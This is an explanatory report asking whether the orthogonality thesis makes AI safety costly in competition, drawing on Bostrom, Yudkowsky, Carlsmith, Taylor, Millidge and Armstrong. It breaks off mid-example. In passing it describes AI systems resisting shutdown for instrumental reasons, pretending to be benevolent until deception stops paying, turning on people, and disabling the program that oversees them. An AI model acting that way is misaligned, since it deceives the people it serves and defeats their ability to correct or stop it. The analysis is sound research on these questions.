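# Does the orthogonality thesis imply that safety must be costly under competition?

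## What is the orthogonality thesis, and what is an alignment tax?

The orthogonality thesis holds that an artificial intelligence (AI) system's intelligence and its final goals are separate matters, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). People have drawn opposite conclusions from it about competition. Some infer that safe AI systems must lose to unsafe ones, because intelligence doesn't bring good goals with it and a rival without scruples has more options. Others conclude that safety need not be costly, because a good goal doesn't make a system less capable.

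Two developers might have equally good researchers, the same computing power and the same customers. One releases its model as soon as it works well. The other also trains its model to pursue the goals its makers intend, checks whether the training worked, and rules out certain behaviour, such as deceiving people or resisting shutdown. This extra work takes weeks, as well as staff and computing time. If both are competing for the lead, does the cautious developer have to fall behind? And if it does, is that because of the nature of intelligence and goals, or only because current methods are clumsy?

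Developers already face choices of this kind. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from a large body of data.) *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the full passage, in which Amodei adds that those companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese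 models.

Outsiders have little beyond the company's word for the delay. A commenter under the LessWrong post wondered whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs, and the blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date. The same blog post concedes that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also warned investors there that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

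### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom states the thesis this way: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He explains that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like those of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, each point stands for an agent with that pairing, and if the thesis is right, nearly every point is a possible agent.

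Bostrom uses "intelligence" and "final goal" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. By "intelligence" he means something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whatever those ends are. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Someone who saves money to travel, for example, does not have money as a final goal.

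His examples are deliberately odd. An AI's only fundamental goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, to calculate the decimals of pi forever, or to bring about as many paperclips as possible. An AI with any of these goals could still be highly intelligent. A superintelligent sand-counter, one far beyond human ability, would design better instruments and foresee more obstacles than a less intelligent one, and its intelligence would give it no reason to lose interest in counting sand.

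The main argument for the thesis is that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal. Bostrom finds further support in David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything about what is good and still have no desire to pursue it. The thesis does not depend on Hume, because it would also hold if, for example, an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation that came from its beliefs.

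Because "intelligence" has a narrow meaning here, the thesis also doesn't depend on whether preferences can be irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit held that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on this, because the man may still plan flawlessly and so count as highly intelligent. Bostrom treats morality the same way, allowing that there may be moral facts that any fully rational being would grasp and act on. A system could lack whatever faculty that requires and still have great influence on the world.

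The words "more or less" leave room for a few exceptions, which Bostrom regards as weak constraints. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, since these place demands on memory. To have a goal at all, a system may also need to integrate it with its decision-making, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. An intelligent mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The limits on memory and processing affect weak systems with elaborate goals, so they don't prevent a highly capable system from having humane values. The third exception concerns which pairings of intelligence and goals last once a mind can rewrite itself.

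The orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice, even for people who knew how to build one. Later writers have defended stronger versions, which add a claim about how hard such agents are to build.

### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom argues that intelligent machines with very different final goals would still behave alike in some respects. Instrumental convergence is the claim that such agents will seek many of the same means, because those means help with almost any goal.

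Self-preservation is one of them. If a system's goal extends into the future, the system can often do more to achieve it by continuing to run. This gives it a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own survival. A sand-counter, for example, would have a reason to resist being switched off because it can't count sand while it is off.

Resources are another, because with mature technology, space, matter and energy can serve almost any project. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use material from elsewhere to build computers that plan better and defences for the territory it values. A modest goal does not guarantee restraint. Bostrom describes an agent that wants to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check and recheck that there really are 32 and that each meets the specification, as long as no other action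 would serve its goal better.

Bostrom adds a qualification that matters for races. Most of his examples concern a superintelligence without serious rivals. Agents competing with others of similar power may find that acquiring more resources is not worthwhile, and a latecomer may find that others already hold everything within reach. He grants that nobody yet fully understands how strategic considerations complicate such cases.

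His own conclusion is that a system whose goal is to calculate pi could be dangerous, because it might cooperate with people only while cooperation yields the most digits, and then turn on them. This gives developers a reason to want safety constraints, which are limits on what a system may do, such as bans on deceiving people or resisting shutdown. But the same reasoning suggests that the constraints would make a system less effective. If staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal, then limiting how a system may do either would seem to hinder it, whatever its goal.

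### The alignment tax

An aligned system has the goals, and keeps to the limits, that its makers intended. The alignment tax is what developers give up by building such a system instead of an unaligned one. *Alignment Tax*, by markovial and Dakara, points out that the word "tax" can mislead, because developers may give up time, computing or performance as well as money. It describes two extremes. If there is no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. At the maximum, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, and developers must choose between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI at all. Markovial and Dakara expect real cases to lie in between. Under competition, a tax well below the maximum can be prohibitive, because it only has to be large enough for rivals to overtake the developer.

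*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from the early years of commercial language models, divides the tax into three kinds: worse performance, more development effort and expense, and a longer time before release. It proposes measuring the performance tax on a task as the percentage of extra computing an aligned model needs, at the time of use, to match the unaligned model. For example, if the aligned model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to do as well as the unaligned model does with one, the tax is 100 per cent. This tax can also be negative, because alignment training sometimes raises a model's scores.

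Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, argues that the tax is widely discussed but has not been formally characterised, and offers a geometric definition. It assumes that a model represents concepts as directions in a space of many dimensions. One direction corresponds to safety, and the model's capabilities span a subspace, a kind of plane within the larger space. The tax rate is the squared projection of the safety direction onto that subspace, which for a direction of length one equals cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the direction and the subspace. The rate is 0 at 90 degrees, one half at 45 degrees, and 1 when the safety direction lies wholly inside the capability subspace. The definition leaves out salaries and delays. Young's angle describes the inside of one model, whereas Bostrom's axes describe all possible agents, so a right angle between Bostrom's axes does not guarantee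 one inside any particular model.

The most useful distinction for questions about competition comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* He separates the disadvantage of having to point an AI at good values from the disadvantage that comes from the values themselves. This report calls the first the pointing cost and the second the content cost.

Pointing cost is what a developer spends on getting a system to have the intended goal and on checking that it does. It may be high because it is hard to give an AI any particular goal, or because, as Carlsmith suggests, goodness is harder to measure than something like clicks. A typical expense is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI made InstructGPT from its language model GPT-3 in this way. *Distinguishing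 three alignment taxes* gives a rough guess that this work, including human labellers, computing and researchers' time, cost 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3.

An alignment tax can also take the form of delay. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that ability against unauthorised behaviour. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (Exame, 2026) reported that the company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

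Content cost comes from what the goal or constraint requires, so it remains even if pointing adds no cost. Carlsmith gives the example of deontological constraints, which are rules that forbid certain acts even when those acts would do good. Two systems might negotiate for rival firms, each with exactly the goals its makers wanted, at no extra expense. One refuses to lie or steal, while the other does both whenever that gives it an advantage. If the honest system loses a deal because of this, a better training method would not fix the problem, because training has already produced the honesty its makers wanted.

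Real expenses do not always fit under one heading. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious restrictions that also made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. The loss was a pointing cost to the extent that the restrictions blocked more than OpenAI intended, and a content cost to the extent that OpenAI meant to forbid things customers wanted. Part of Anthropic's six-week delay may not belong to the alignment tax. The work on alignment is a pointing cost, but a developer with no interest in alignment might also want to protect its weights from theft.

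What people can do about the tax depends on the kind of cost. markovial and Dakara report two approaches from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Companies and governments can be willing to pay the tax, or researchers can reduce it. Better methods can lower a pointing cost. A content cost remains unless someone changes the goal or the rule, or finds another way to get the benefit lost by following the rule.

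### The strong and the weak claim

The strong form of the claim that safety is costly under competition is that aligned systems must lose. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) disputes one version, in which people will either refuse to use any method that carries an alignment tax or lose to competitors who refuse. Carlsmith sketches a broader version, which he calls a "vibe" and wants to examine before anyone accepts it. In this version, power wins competitions, and power is not the same as goodness, so every opportunity to sacrifice some goodness for power may improve one's chances, and goodness loses in a future with a lot of competition.

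The weak claim is that every aligned system carries some alignment tax, meaning that there is an unaligned system that is at least slightly cheaper, quicker to build or more capable. An aligned system could still win, for instance because its developer had a head start or because the law held everyone to the same standard. If it won despite its tax, that would refute the strong claim but not the weak one, while an aligned system with no tax would count against both. Either claim could also be true for reasons unrelated to orthogonality, so evidence of an alignment tax today does not by itself show that the orthogonality thesis implies one.

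Both claims concern competitive settings, in which several developers or systems seek the same resources or the same lead, and winning brings further power. Carlsmith does not strictly define competition, but his examples are evolution, war and rivalry between firms. He looks for scarcity, agents on both sides, and some process that searches among competitors or their strategies. He excludes games of pure chance. He is particularly interested in cases where winning makes further wins easier, because a small lag can then grow with every round.

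In the most familiar case, which is commercial, several companies start with roughly equal models, and one accepts worse performance on some task for the sake of alignment. Customers who care about that task then move to a competitor. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* suggests that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive here, because customers can switch easily. Its evidence is thin. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, two rivals of DALL·E 2, launched with fewer restrictions and saw wider adoption, but the post notes that the products also differed in other ways. The tolerable tax can be far larger outside a market. The post considers a tenfold or even a hundredfold performance tax potentially acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research and don't compete with other products.

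Developers compete for staff as well as customers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but describes a "Race to the Top" that counteracts it. Recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice say so to the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious stake in this account and supports it with anecdotes, not figures. If the effect is real, a safety measure that slows a developer's models may also help it hire the people who build them, so the developer would lose less ground to competitors than the delay alone suggests.

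## Does the thesis entail that safety is costly?

The orthogonality thesis does not entail that aligned systems lose to unaligned ones, or even that they cost more. Anyone who wants either conclusion has to add premises about which systems developers build, what alignment costs and how the competition works. Written out in full, the argument that aligned systems must lose looks roughly like this:

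1. More or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal.
2. So for almost any aligned system, an equally intelligent unaligned system is possible.
3. Some developer builds an unaligned system of this kind and competes with it.
4. The aligned system costs more, takes longer to release or performs worse.
5. That disadvantage is larger than any lead its developer has.
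6. No law, agreement or other restraint on competition cancels the disadvantage.
7. So the aligned system loses.

Premise 1 is the orthogonality thesis, and only premise 2 follows from it. Premises 3 to 6 are claims about engineering, markets and law, and any of them could be false even if the thesis is true. The weak claim, that every aligned system carries some alignment tax, is a general version of premise 4, so it doesn't follow from the thesis either.

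In one imaginary world, developers can set a finished AI system's goal directly, and a humane goal takes no longer to set than any other. In another, developers can only instil goals through training, and a humane goal takes ten times as much training as the goal of maximising sales. The orthogonality thesis holds in both worlds, because every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible. But the pointing cost is close to zero in the first world and high in the second, so the thesis alone doesn't determine the cost.

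A system could achieve less than an equally intelligent one because its goal is harder to reach or because it refuses to use some of the available means. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with such a disadvantage but does not imply one.

The thesis has a similarly limited role in the better-known argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats the thesis as one of two significant premises the argument needs in addition to instrumental convergence. The thesis implies that we can't conclude that a system cares about human welfare or is averse to power just because it is very capable.

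### What developers build, and at what cost

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and one of the thesis's main defenders, describes it as a claim about the space of possible designs. He says that it has no bearing on whether anyone would want to build a paperclip maker or a kind AI, and that it doesn't require every design to be compatible with every goal. His example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent whose goals can only be direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. Giving AIXI-tl the goal of creating huge diamonds in the outside world would be hard, although some other design could have that goal.

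This matters in a race because developers can only choose among the few designs they know how to build. If those designs resemble AIXI-tl, an aligned version may take far more resources to build or be out of reach. If they can easily be given humane goals, it may take few extra resources. Premise 3 is also less strange than it looks, because a developer that would never want to sell a paperclip maximiser could still end up with an unaligned system just by skipping the work of finding out what goals its system has.

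The most important text on the cost of alignment is Bostrom's footnote, where he says that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, not what is "practically easy". He is warning against optimism, but the same reasoning also rules out pessimism, because a logically possible pairing of intelligence and goals may be either difficult or easy to build.

Bostrom says elsewhere in the paper that it is "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. This claim is separate from the orthogonality thesis, and it would not settle premise 4 even if it were true. A company's competitors sell systems that write code and answer questions, and few customers would pay for one that only calculated pi. If those systems need complicated goals to do this work, the difference in difficulty between building them and building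 an aligned system is smaller than Bostrom's comparison suggests. The difference would stay large only if a system with a very simple goal could learn to serve customers as a means to that goal.

Some of the thesis's most pessimistic defenders also separate the two questions. *Orthogonality*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that the thesis has no bearing on how easy or hard it is to create an AI with one objective or another. Any method of making AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others. According to the website, gradient descent, the gradual adjustment developers use to train current models, favours only complex, weird and unintended preferences. If that is right, the pointing cost is high, but the website explicitly describes this point as unrelated to orthogonality.

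Premises 5 and 6 depend on facts about a particular race. Suppose alignment work takes six weeks. A developer with a three-month lead would still release its system about seven weeks before its nearest rival, but a developer with a one-month lead would release about two weeks after its rival. If the law required the same six weeks of work from everyone, the work would not shorten either developer's lead.

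### Three versions of the thesis

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three claims. The most modest is Bostrom's own, that more or less any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible. The *If Anyone Builds It* website argues for this with an example about tiny titanium cubes. Someone who could feed their family only by selling such cubes would work out how to make them, however boring they found the work. If one mind can do these calculations for money, another mind could exist that acts on the same calculations directly, without being paid.

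Strong orthogonality is the further claim that building an intelligent agent to pursue a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Yudkowsky allows that some goals are impossible to pursue, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. But if aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. According to strong orthogonality, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could make them at least as well as people working for the aliens' money. It wouldn't need a blind spot to stop it from noticing that paperclips are pointless.

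Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, rejects strong orthogonality but gives a useful way to state it, in terms of the length of the computer code needed to specify an agent:

length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + a constant

If two agents are equally intelligent, their code differs in length only because of their goals. If the intelligence took a billion bits to specify, a humane goal a million and a paperclip goal a thousand, the humane agent's code would be about 0.1 per cent longer. These numbers are invented, and code length is a poor guide to how much work an agent takes to develop. A humane goal might take up very little code but still require years of research to find. So strong orthogonality doesn't imply that giving an agent a chosen goal takes no effort.

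Strong orthogonality doesn't rule out every content cost either, because some goals are harder to achieve than others. If lying would help, then "win this contract without lying" is a harder goal than "win this contract", and an agent that pursues it will sometimes fail where an agent willing to lie would succeed. Strong orthogonality only rules out that having the harder goal also makes the agent worse at thinking and planning.

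The most ambitious version is about what happens in practice. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum essay from April 2026, calls it "empirical orthogonality". This is the claim that arbitrary goals would survive realistic training, self-modification and competition. The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser exists somewhere in the space of possible minds, but denies that one is a plausible outcome of these processes. (The "strong orthogonality" in its title is this empirical claim, which differs from Yudkowsky's.)

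Bostrom's argument supports only the claim that a capable system could have any goal. People can easily slide from this claim to stronger ones, partly because those who know some statistics may take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". They come to believe that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice, and then conclude that a capable system will almost certainly have an inhuman goal, since humane goals are a tiny fraction of all goals.

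One of Yudkowsky's arguments has the same limit. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and the claim that some mind has a certain property has that many chances to be true. This is a good reason not to declare a kind of mind impossible. It is weak evidence about which kinds developers will make, because developers don't pick minds at random. Optimists make a similar mistake if they conclude that someone can build a capable aligned system at no extra cost just because such a system is possible.

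### What each case implies for cost

What matters for competition is how intelligence and goals are related in the systems developers can actually build. The table sets out five possibilities.

| Relation between intelligence and goals | What it implies for the cost of an aligned system |
|---|---|
| Any pairing is possible, but nothing more is true in general | Nothing follows. The tax could be large, small, zero or negative. |
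| Strong orthogonality holds | The goal itself carries no capability penalty. Pointing may still be expensive, and rules about means may still cost something. |
| Greater intelligence tends to bring better values | Pointing gets cheaper as systems become more capable, and the tax may be negative. |
| Greater intelligence tends to bring a desire for power | The content cost is positive, even if pointing is free. |
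| Goals and capability are entangled, with no general direction | The cost varies from goal to goal and from design to design. |

The last row is close to Taylor's own view. An agent must represent its goal in terms of the things it believes exist, and these beliefs change as it becomes more intelligent. Paperclips are a natural category at roughly human level, but less so for a system that describes the world in terms of fundamental physics. Taylor knows of no satisfactory way to carry an old goal over into a new picture of the world. Some goals also reuse machinery a mind already uses for thinking, which makes them easier to add than the formula above suggests. An aligned system could gain or lose from this, depending on whether its goal or its rival's fits better with that machinery.

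Taylor guesses, "very intuitively and roughly", that intelligence and values are only 3 degrees apart, but admits to being unsure what question this answers. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes a related position, arguing from biology that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Even if this is true of animals, it doesn't establish how much a humane goal would disadvantage a trained model, if at all, because developers might or might not be able to set a model's goals separately from its capability.

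### If intelligence brings better values

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, rejects the "practically-relevant version" of the thesis and says he believes at most in the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, but thinks that so thoroughly separating intelligence from good goals would normally take some effort. His main evidence is human history. Education has helped people achieve their goals, and he thinks it has also improved those goals, contributing to the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women.

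Aaronson also treats the Second World War as a huge test of the thesis. He argues that the more moral side won partly because it attracted smarter and more thoughtful people. If AI developers compete for talent in the same way, the alignment tax could be negative, as in Amodei's account of recruits who choose a company for its safety practices. But the war is a single case, and it is a doubtful one because the winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union. The people involved were also all human, and humans may have a link between learning and kindness that machines lack.

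A more philosophical argument does not depend on history. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, sets out a version that he attributes to Olle Häggström. If there are objective moral truths, if they can be known, and if anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it, then a superintelligence would know what is right and want to do it. The first and third premises have substantial support among philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, the claim about motivation. Dung points out that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so one can't assume that the two views usually go together.

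Bostrom's reply, that a system could be blind to moral truths and still plan well, has a weak point. To outwit people, a system has to predict them, and people's moral beliefs affect what they do. If the system can't understand morality, it may plan badly whenever people are involved.

Dung's answer doesn't require any such gap in understanding. A superintelligence might give the best available answers to moral questions without caring about the answers. It might also be able to reconsider its goal, but if it wanted only paperclips, it would normally have no reason to adopt another goal, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Dung argues that internalism doesn't rule this out, because it is a view about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, an internalist will conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but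 that conclusion doesn't make the machine any safer.

Dung thinks a successful objection would have to show that a system needs certain final goals in order to have, or learn, certain problem-solving abilities. He discusses a proposal by the philosopher Peter Railton that comes close. Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other, citing cognitive deficits in psychopaths as part of his evidence. If he is right, removing a system's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence would be difficult, and the careless developer would have the weaker product. But this is a hypothesis about how minds usually develop, and Dung notes that it is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis. It also concerns moral sensitivity, and on Dung's account a system could have that without being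 motivated to act on it.

Even if AI systems did tend towards good values, some costs of safety would remain. Developers would spend less on pointing systems at the right goals, but an honest system could still lose a contract to a dishonest one. A system that worked out for itself what is right might also refuse to do what its makers intended, which would make it moral but not aligned.

### If intelligence brings a desire for power

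Intelligence might instead push goals in a direction unrelated to morality. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which draws on the philosopher Nick Land, argues that competition favours systems that value intelligence and capability for their own sake. Its reason is that keeping a narrow goal takes extra work, which it calls an "alignment tax". As a paperclip maximiser learns more, it has to keep translating "paperclip" into its new picture of the world and resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable. A rival that simply wants more capability has less to translate, and so may win.

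The essay's example is a silly goal, but the argument would also apply to many good ones. "Human welfare" is also a human-scale concept, and a system that valued it would have to preserve it through every change in its understanding. The system would have this cost even if giving it exactly the right goal had taken no effort, so this is a content cost, and better training methods would not obviously remove it.

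Yudkowsky reports a related worry from Paul Christiano, but cautions that he may not be quoting Christiano correctly. Christiano gives some significant probability to the idea that only certain goals can remain stable when a powerful system reflects on itself, though he does not think this is the most likely possibility. The stable goals might not include human-friendly ones. This could happen if, for instance, a system retraining its own parts could only supervise them properly on goals that are direct functions of sense data. Yudkowsky notes that this would be bad for alignment.

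The best support for the view that aligned systems must lose is a denial of orthogonality. If strong orthogonality held, a system with a humane goal could plan as well as one that valued power for its own sake, and it could seek power as a means wherever that helped. It might still lose some contests if its goal ruled out lying or was harder to achieve, but strong orthogonality does not imply that these losses would be decisive. The essay's argument goes further, implying that keeping a humane goal would itself make a system less capable. That contradicts both strong and empirical orthogonality, but not Bostrom's claim about possibility.

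A pessimist could accept strong orthogonality and argue instead from the difficulty of pointing a system at the intended goals. That difficulty might well decide a close race, but it depends on current methods and could shrink as they improve. It is therefore better evidence that aligned systems may lose for now than that they must lose.

Even the argument about power needs premises 5 and 6. A small translation cost would not make a system lose if it had a large lead or legal protection. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* says only that the system with the narrow goal "may lose", and supports this with analogies from evolution and human history, not with experiments on AI systems. It names results that would count against its claim, such as a finding that agents optimising for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals in complex environments.

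### What the thesis does give the pessimist

The orthogonality thesis is a good reason not to count on competition to remove badly motivated AI systems. Competition often removes bad products, as when an airline whose planes keep crashing loses its passengers, but a bad goal need not make an AI system worse at its work.

Yudkowsky considers the objection that a paperclip maximiser would fall behind more curious rivals because it has no interest in subjects like electromagnetism. He replies that anyone who says this is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the maximiser does. If studying electromagnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent maximiser would see that and study it. It would also pretend to be nice for as long as pretending helped. Its customers might then get the same service as they would from a system that really cared about them.

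This is a problem even if the alignment tax is zero. Suppose two systems cost the same and do the same work, but one has a humane goal and the other cooperates only until it no longer needs to. Customers who can't tell them apart have no reason to choose the humane one, so which system wins is a matter of luck. If the humane system is slightly more expensive, customers will favour the other. Eliminating the tax would remove the commercial pressure against alignment without creating any in its favour.

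An AI with a bad goal is also unlikely to correct it. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse, because he doesn't want people to die and can foresee what he would do after taking it. A paperclip maximiser would refuse to become benevolent for the same kind of reason. Yudkowsky concludes from orthogonality that it is possible to build a nice AI, but also possible to try and fail, in which case the AI will not decide to be nice anyway.

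One exception could help aligned systems. Bostrom observes that an agent may miss out on good deals if potential partners can't trust it to keep its commitments. It could then have a reason to make keeping them a final goal, and to let others verify that it has done so. Having that goal would then be a competitive advantage. But this depends on partners being able to inspect an agent's goals. If they can only observe its behaviour, an agent that is pretending to have that goal may look just as trustworthy.

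## Can goals be set separately from capability in practice?

Some designs let a developer change a system's goal without touching the rest of it. In the clearest example, a world model predicts what each possible plan would lead to, a reward function scores the predicted outcomes, and a planner picks the plan with the best score. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), calls this a fully factored model of intelligence and says that before deep learning, people generally expected intelligence to work this way.

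Imagine a hospital robot that carries medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. For each of three routes, its world model predicts how many minutes the trip will take and how many people will have to step out of the robot's way. The table shows how three reward functions would score the routes.

| Route | Minutes | People who step aside | Score for speed only | Score if each person costs 1 point | Score if each person costs 5 points |
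|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 3 | 4 | −3 | −7 | −23 |
| Service corridor | 5 | 1 | −5 | −6 | −10 |
| Outdoor path | 9 | 0 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

If the robot is scored only on speed, it takes the main corridor. If it also loses one point for each person on its route, it takes the service corridor, and if it loses five points per person, it goes outside. It uses the same predictions and planner in all three cases, so it plans equally well whether or not its score counts people. Its deliveries still arrive two minutes later through the service corridor and six minutes later by the outside route, because its goal gives weight to people as well as speed.

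Specifying the robot's goal still takes a little work here. Someone has to decide whether making a person step aside is as bad as a one-minute delay or a five-minute one. The world model also has to predict when people will have to step aside, because no reward function could make the robot considerate if the model predicted only delays.

### From possible goals to chosen goals

If every AI worked like this robot, the orthogonality thesis would be trivially true of the systems people build. In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a version of the thesis for other designs too. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple it, such as one that takes twenty years to check. For nearly all other goals, he argues that highly intelligent agents with those goals could exist. He then argues that if humans can build human-level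 AI at all, they can build it with a very wide range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligent AI they could build, directly or indirectly.

For the first step, Armstrong imagines a designer with unlimited computing power that wants, say, as many paperclips as possible and tries to design a practical AI to make them. Anyone who thinks no such AI could exist has to say that this designer would fail, and that a human society would also fail even with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive. That is hard to believe, but developers in a race have far less time.

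The last step relies on an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. People could connect an oracle to a human-level AI with any goal. The human-level AI would ask the oracle what each available action would lead to, then choose the one that served its goal best. This is the hospital robot's design, with the oracle as the world model. The design only works if someone has already built a human-level AI with the right goal, so the last step depends heavily on the middle one.

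Armstrong's several arguments for the middle step are more convincing as evidence that AIs could have many different goals than as evidence that developers can give an AI a particular goal. He points out that human goals are extremely varied, and claims that people could build an AI with any goal that a human has ever had. This would be true if they could copy a human brain into a computer, because the copy would have the same goal. For other kinds of AI, he argues that human goals are the easiest for us to understand and so the easiest to try to implement, which is a good reason to expect developers to try but a weaker reason to expect them to succeed.

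In another argument, he compares an AI to a person with a gun to their head, who will work hard at almost any task. A developer could build a similar threat into a single system, using a simple program that measures progress towards the goal and punishes or erases the rest of the AI if progress stops. This works only if the program can measure the goal, which would be much harder for human welfare than for the number of paperclips made. The rest of the AI might also do better by disabling the program than by doing the task, an outcome that a developer of an aligned system wants to avoid.

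Armstrong also suggests introducing random errors into an AI to give it new goals, then using evolution to restore its intelligence. This would add to the variety of goals, but it wouldn't help a developer who wanted a specific one. He says his results make the thesis more likely for agents we could build, but don't prove it. For designers, he says, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

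### The price of flexibility

Developers who could build a fully factored system might still choose not to, because it is expensive to run. Millidge distinguishes orthogonality in design, where developers can build an AI for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where a finished AI can switch between arbitrary goals. His argument is only about runtime, so it doesn't contradict Bostrom's thesis.

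Suppose the hospital robot has to make ten turns, with four options each time. A planner that checks every combination considers 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 routes. A robot that has learned from experience which way to turn at each junction makes only ten choices. Practical planners skip most of the hopeless routes, but they still do more work than a robot that follows habits. Millidge describes learning such habits as amortising the computation needed for planning. The developer uses a lot of computation during training, and the system then needs much less each time it acts.

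The drawback appears when the goal changes. A robot trained only for speed has learned to turn left into the main corridor. That habit contains no information about how many people are there, so the developer can't simply supply a new scoring rule and may have to train the robot again. Training can also discard information that another goal would need. In the original deep Q-learning systems, which learned directly from a reward without a separate planner, the network kept only the information that helped it earn that reward.

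This makes it hard to change a system's goal late, whether the change makes the system safer or less safe. A developer who trains a robot for speed and later wants it to be considerate may have to repeat much of the work. If the reward had included consideration from the start, the robot would have formed suitable habits the first time, perhaps with little extra work. So Millidge's argument supports doing alignment work early, but it doesn't show that aligned systems must always take more work to build. It does suggest that mistakes in a reward are hard to fix, and developers may not discover them until they see what a trained system does. Millidge doesn't measure how steep the trade-off between efficiency and flexibility is.

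A commenter under his post adds that how hard a system is to align may depend on what it is trained to do. A chatbot would be easy to align with friendly conversation and hard to align with seeking power, and an AI that plays long-term games would be the opposite. If so, alignment would get harder as developers moved from chatbots to agents that carry out long plans. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this prediction, but one case can't confirm it.

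### Beliefs and values that don't come apart

Millidge treats separation as something developers could achieve if they were willing to accept the trade-offs. Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis holds that agents don't tend to divide neatly into beliefs and values. Taylor rejects both strong orthogonality and what Taylor calls the Diagonality Thesis, the view that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. In Taylor's view, agents have components that change with further thinking, as beliefs do, but don't all converge.

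One of Taylor's arguments is that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the hospital robot believes that a corridor is equally likely to be busy or empty. A detour is worth 3 points either way, while the corridor is worth 0 if it's busy and 5 if it's empty. On average the detour is worth 3 and the corridor 2.5, so the robot takes the detour. A second robot believes that the probability of a busy corridor is two thirds, but gives half as much weight to anything that happens when it is busy. Its averages are:

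detour: ⅔ × 1.5 + ⅓ × 3 = 2

corridor: ⅔ × 0 + ⅓ × 5 ≈ 1.67

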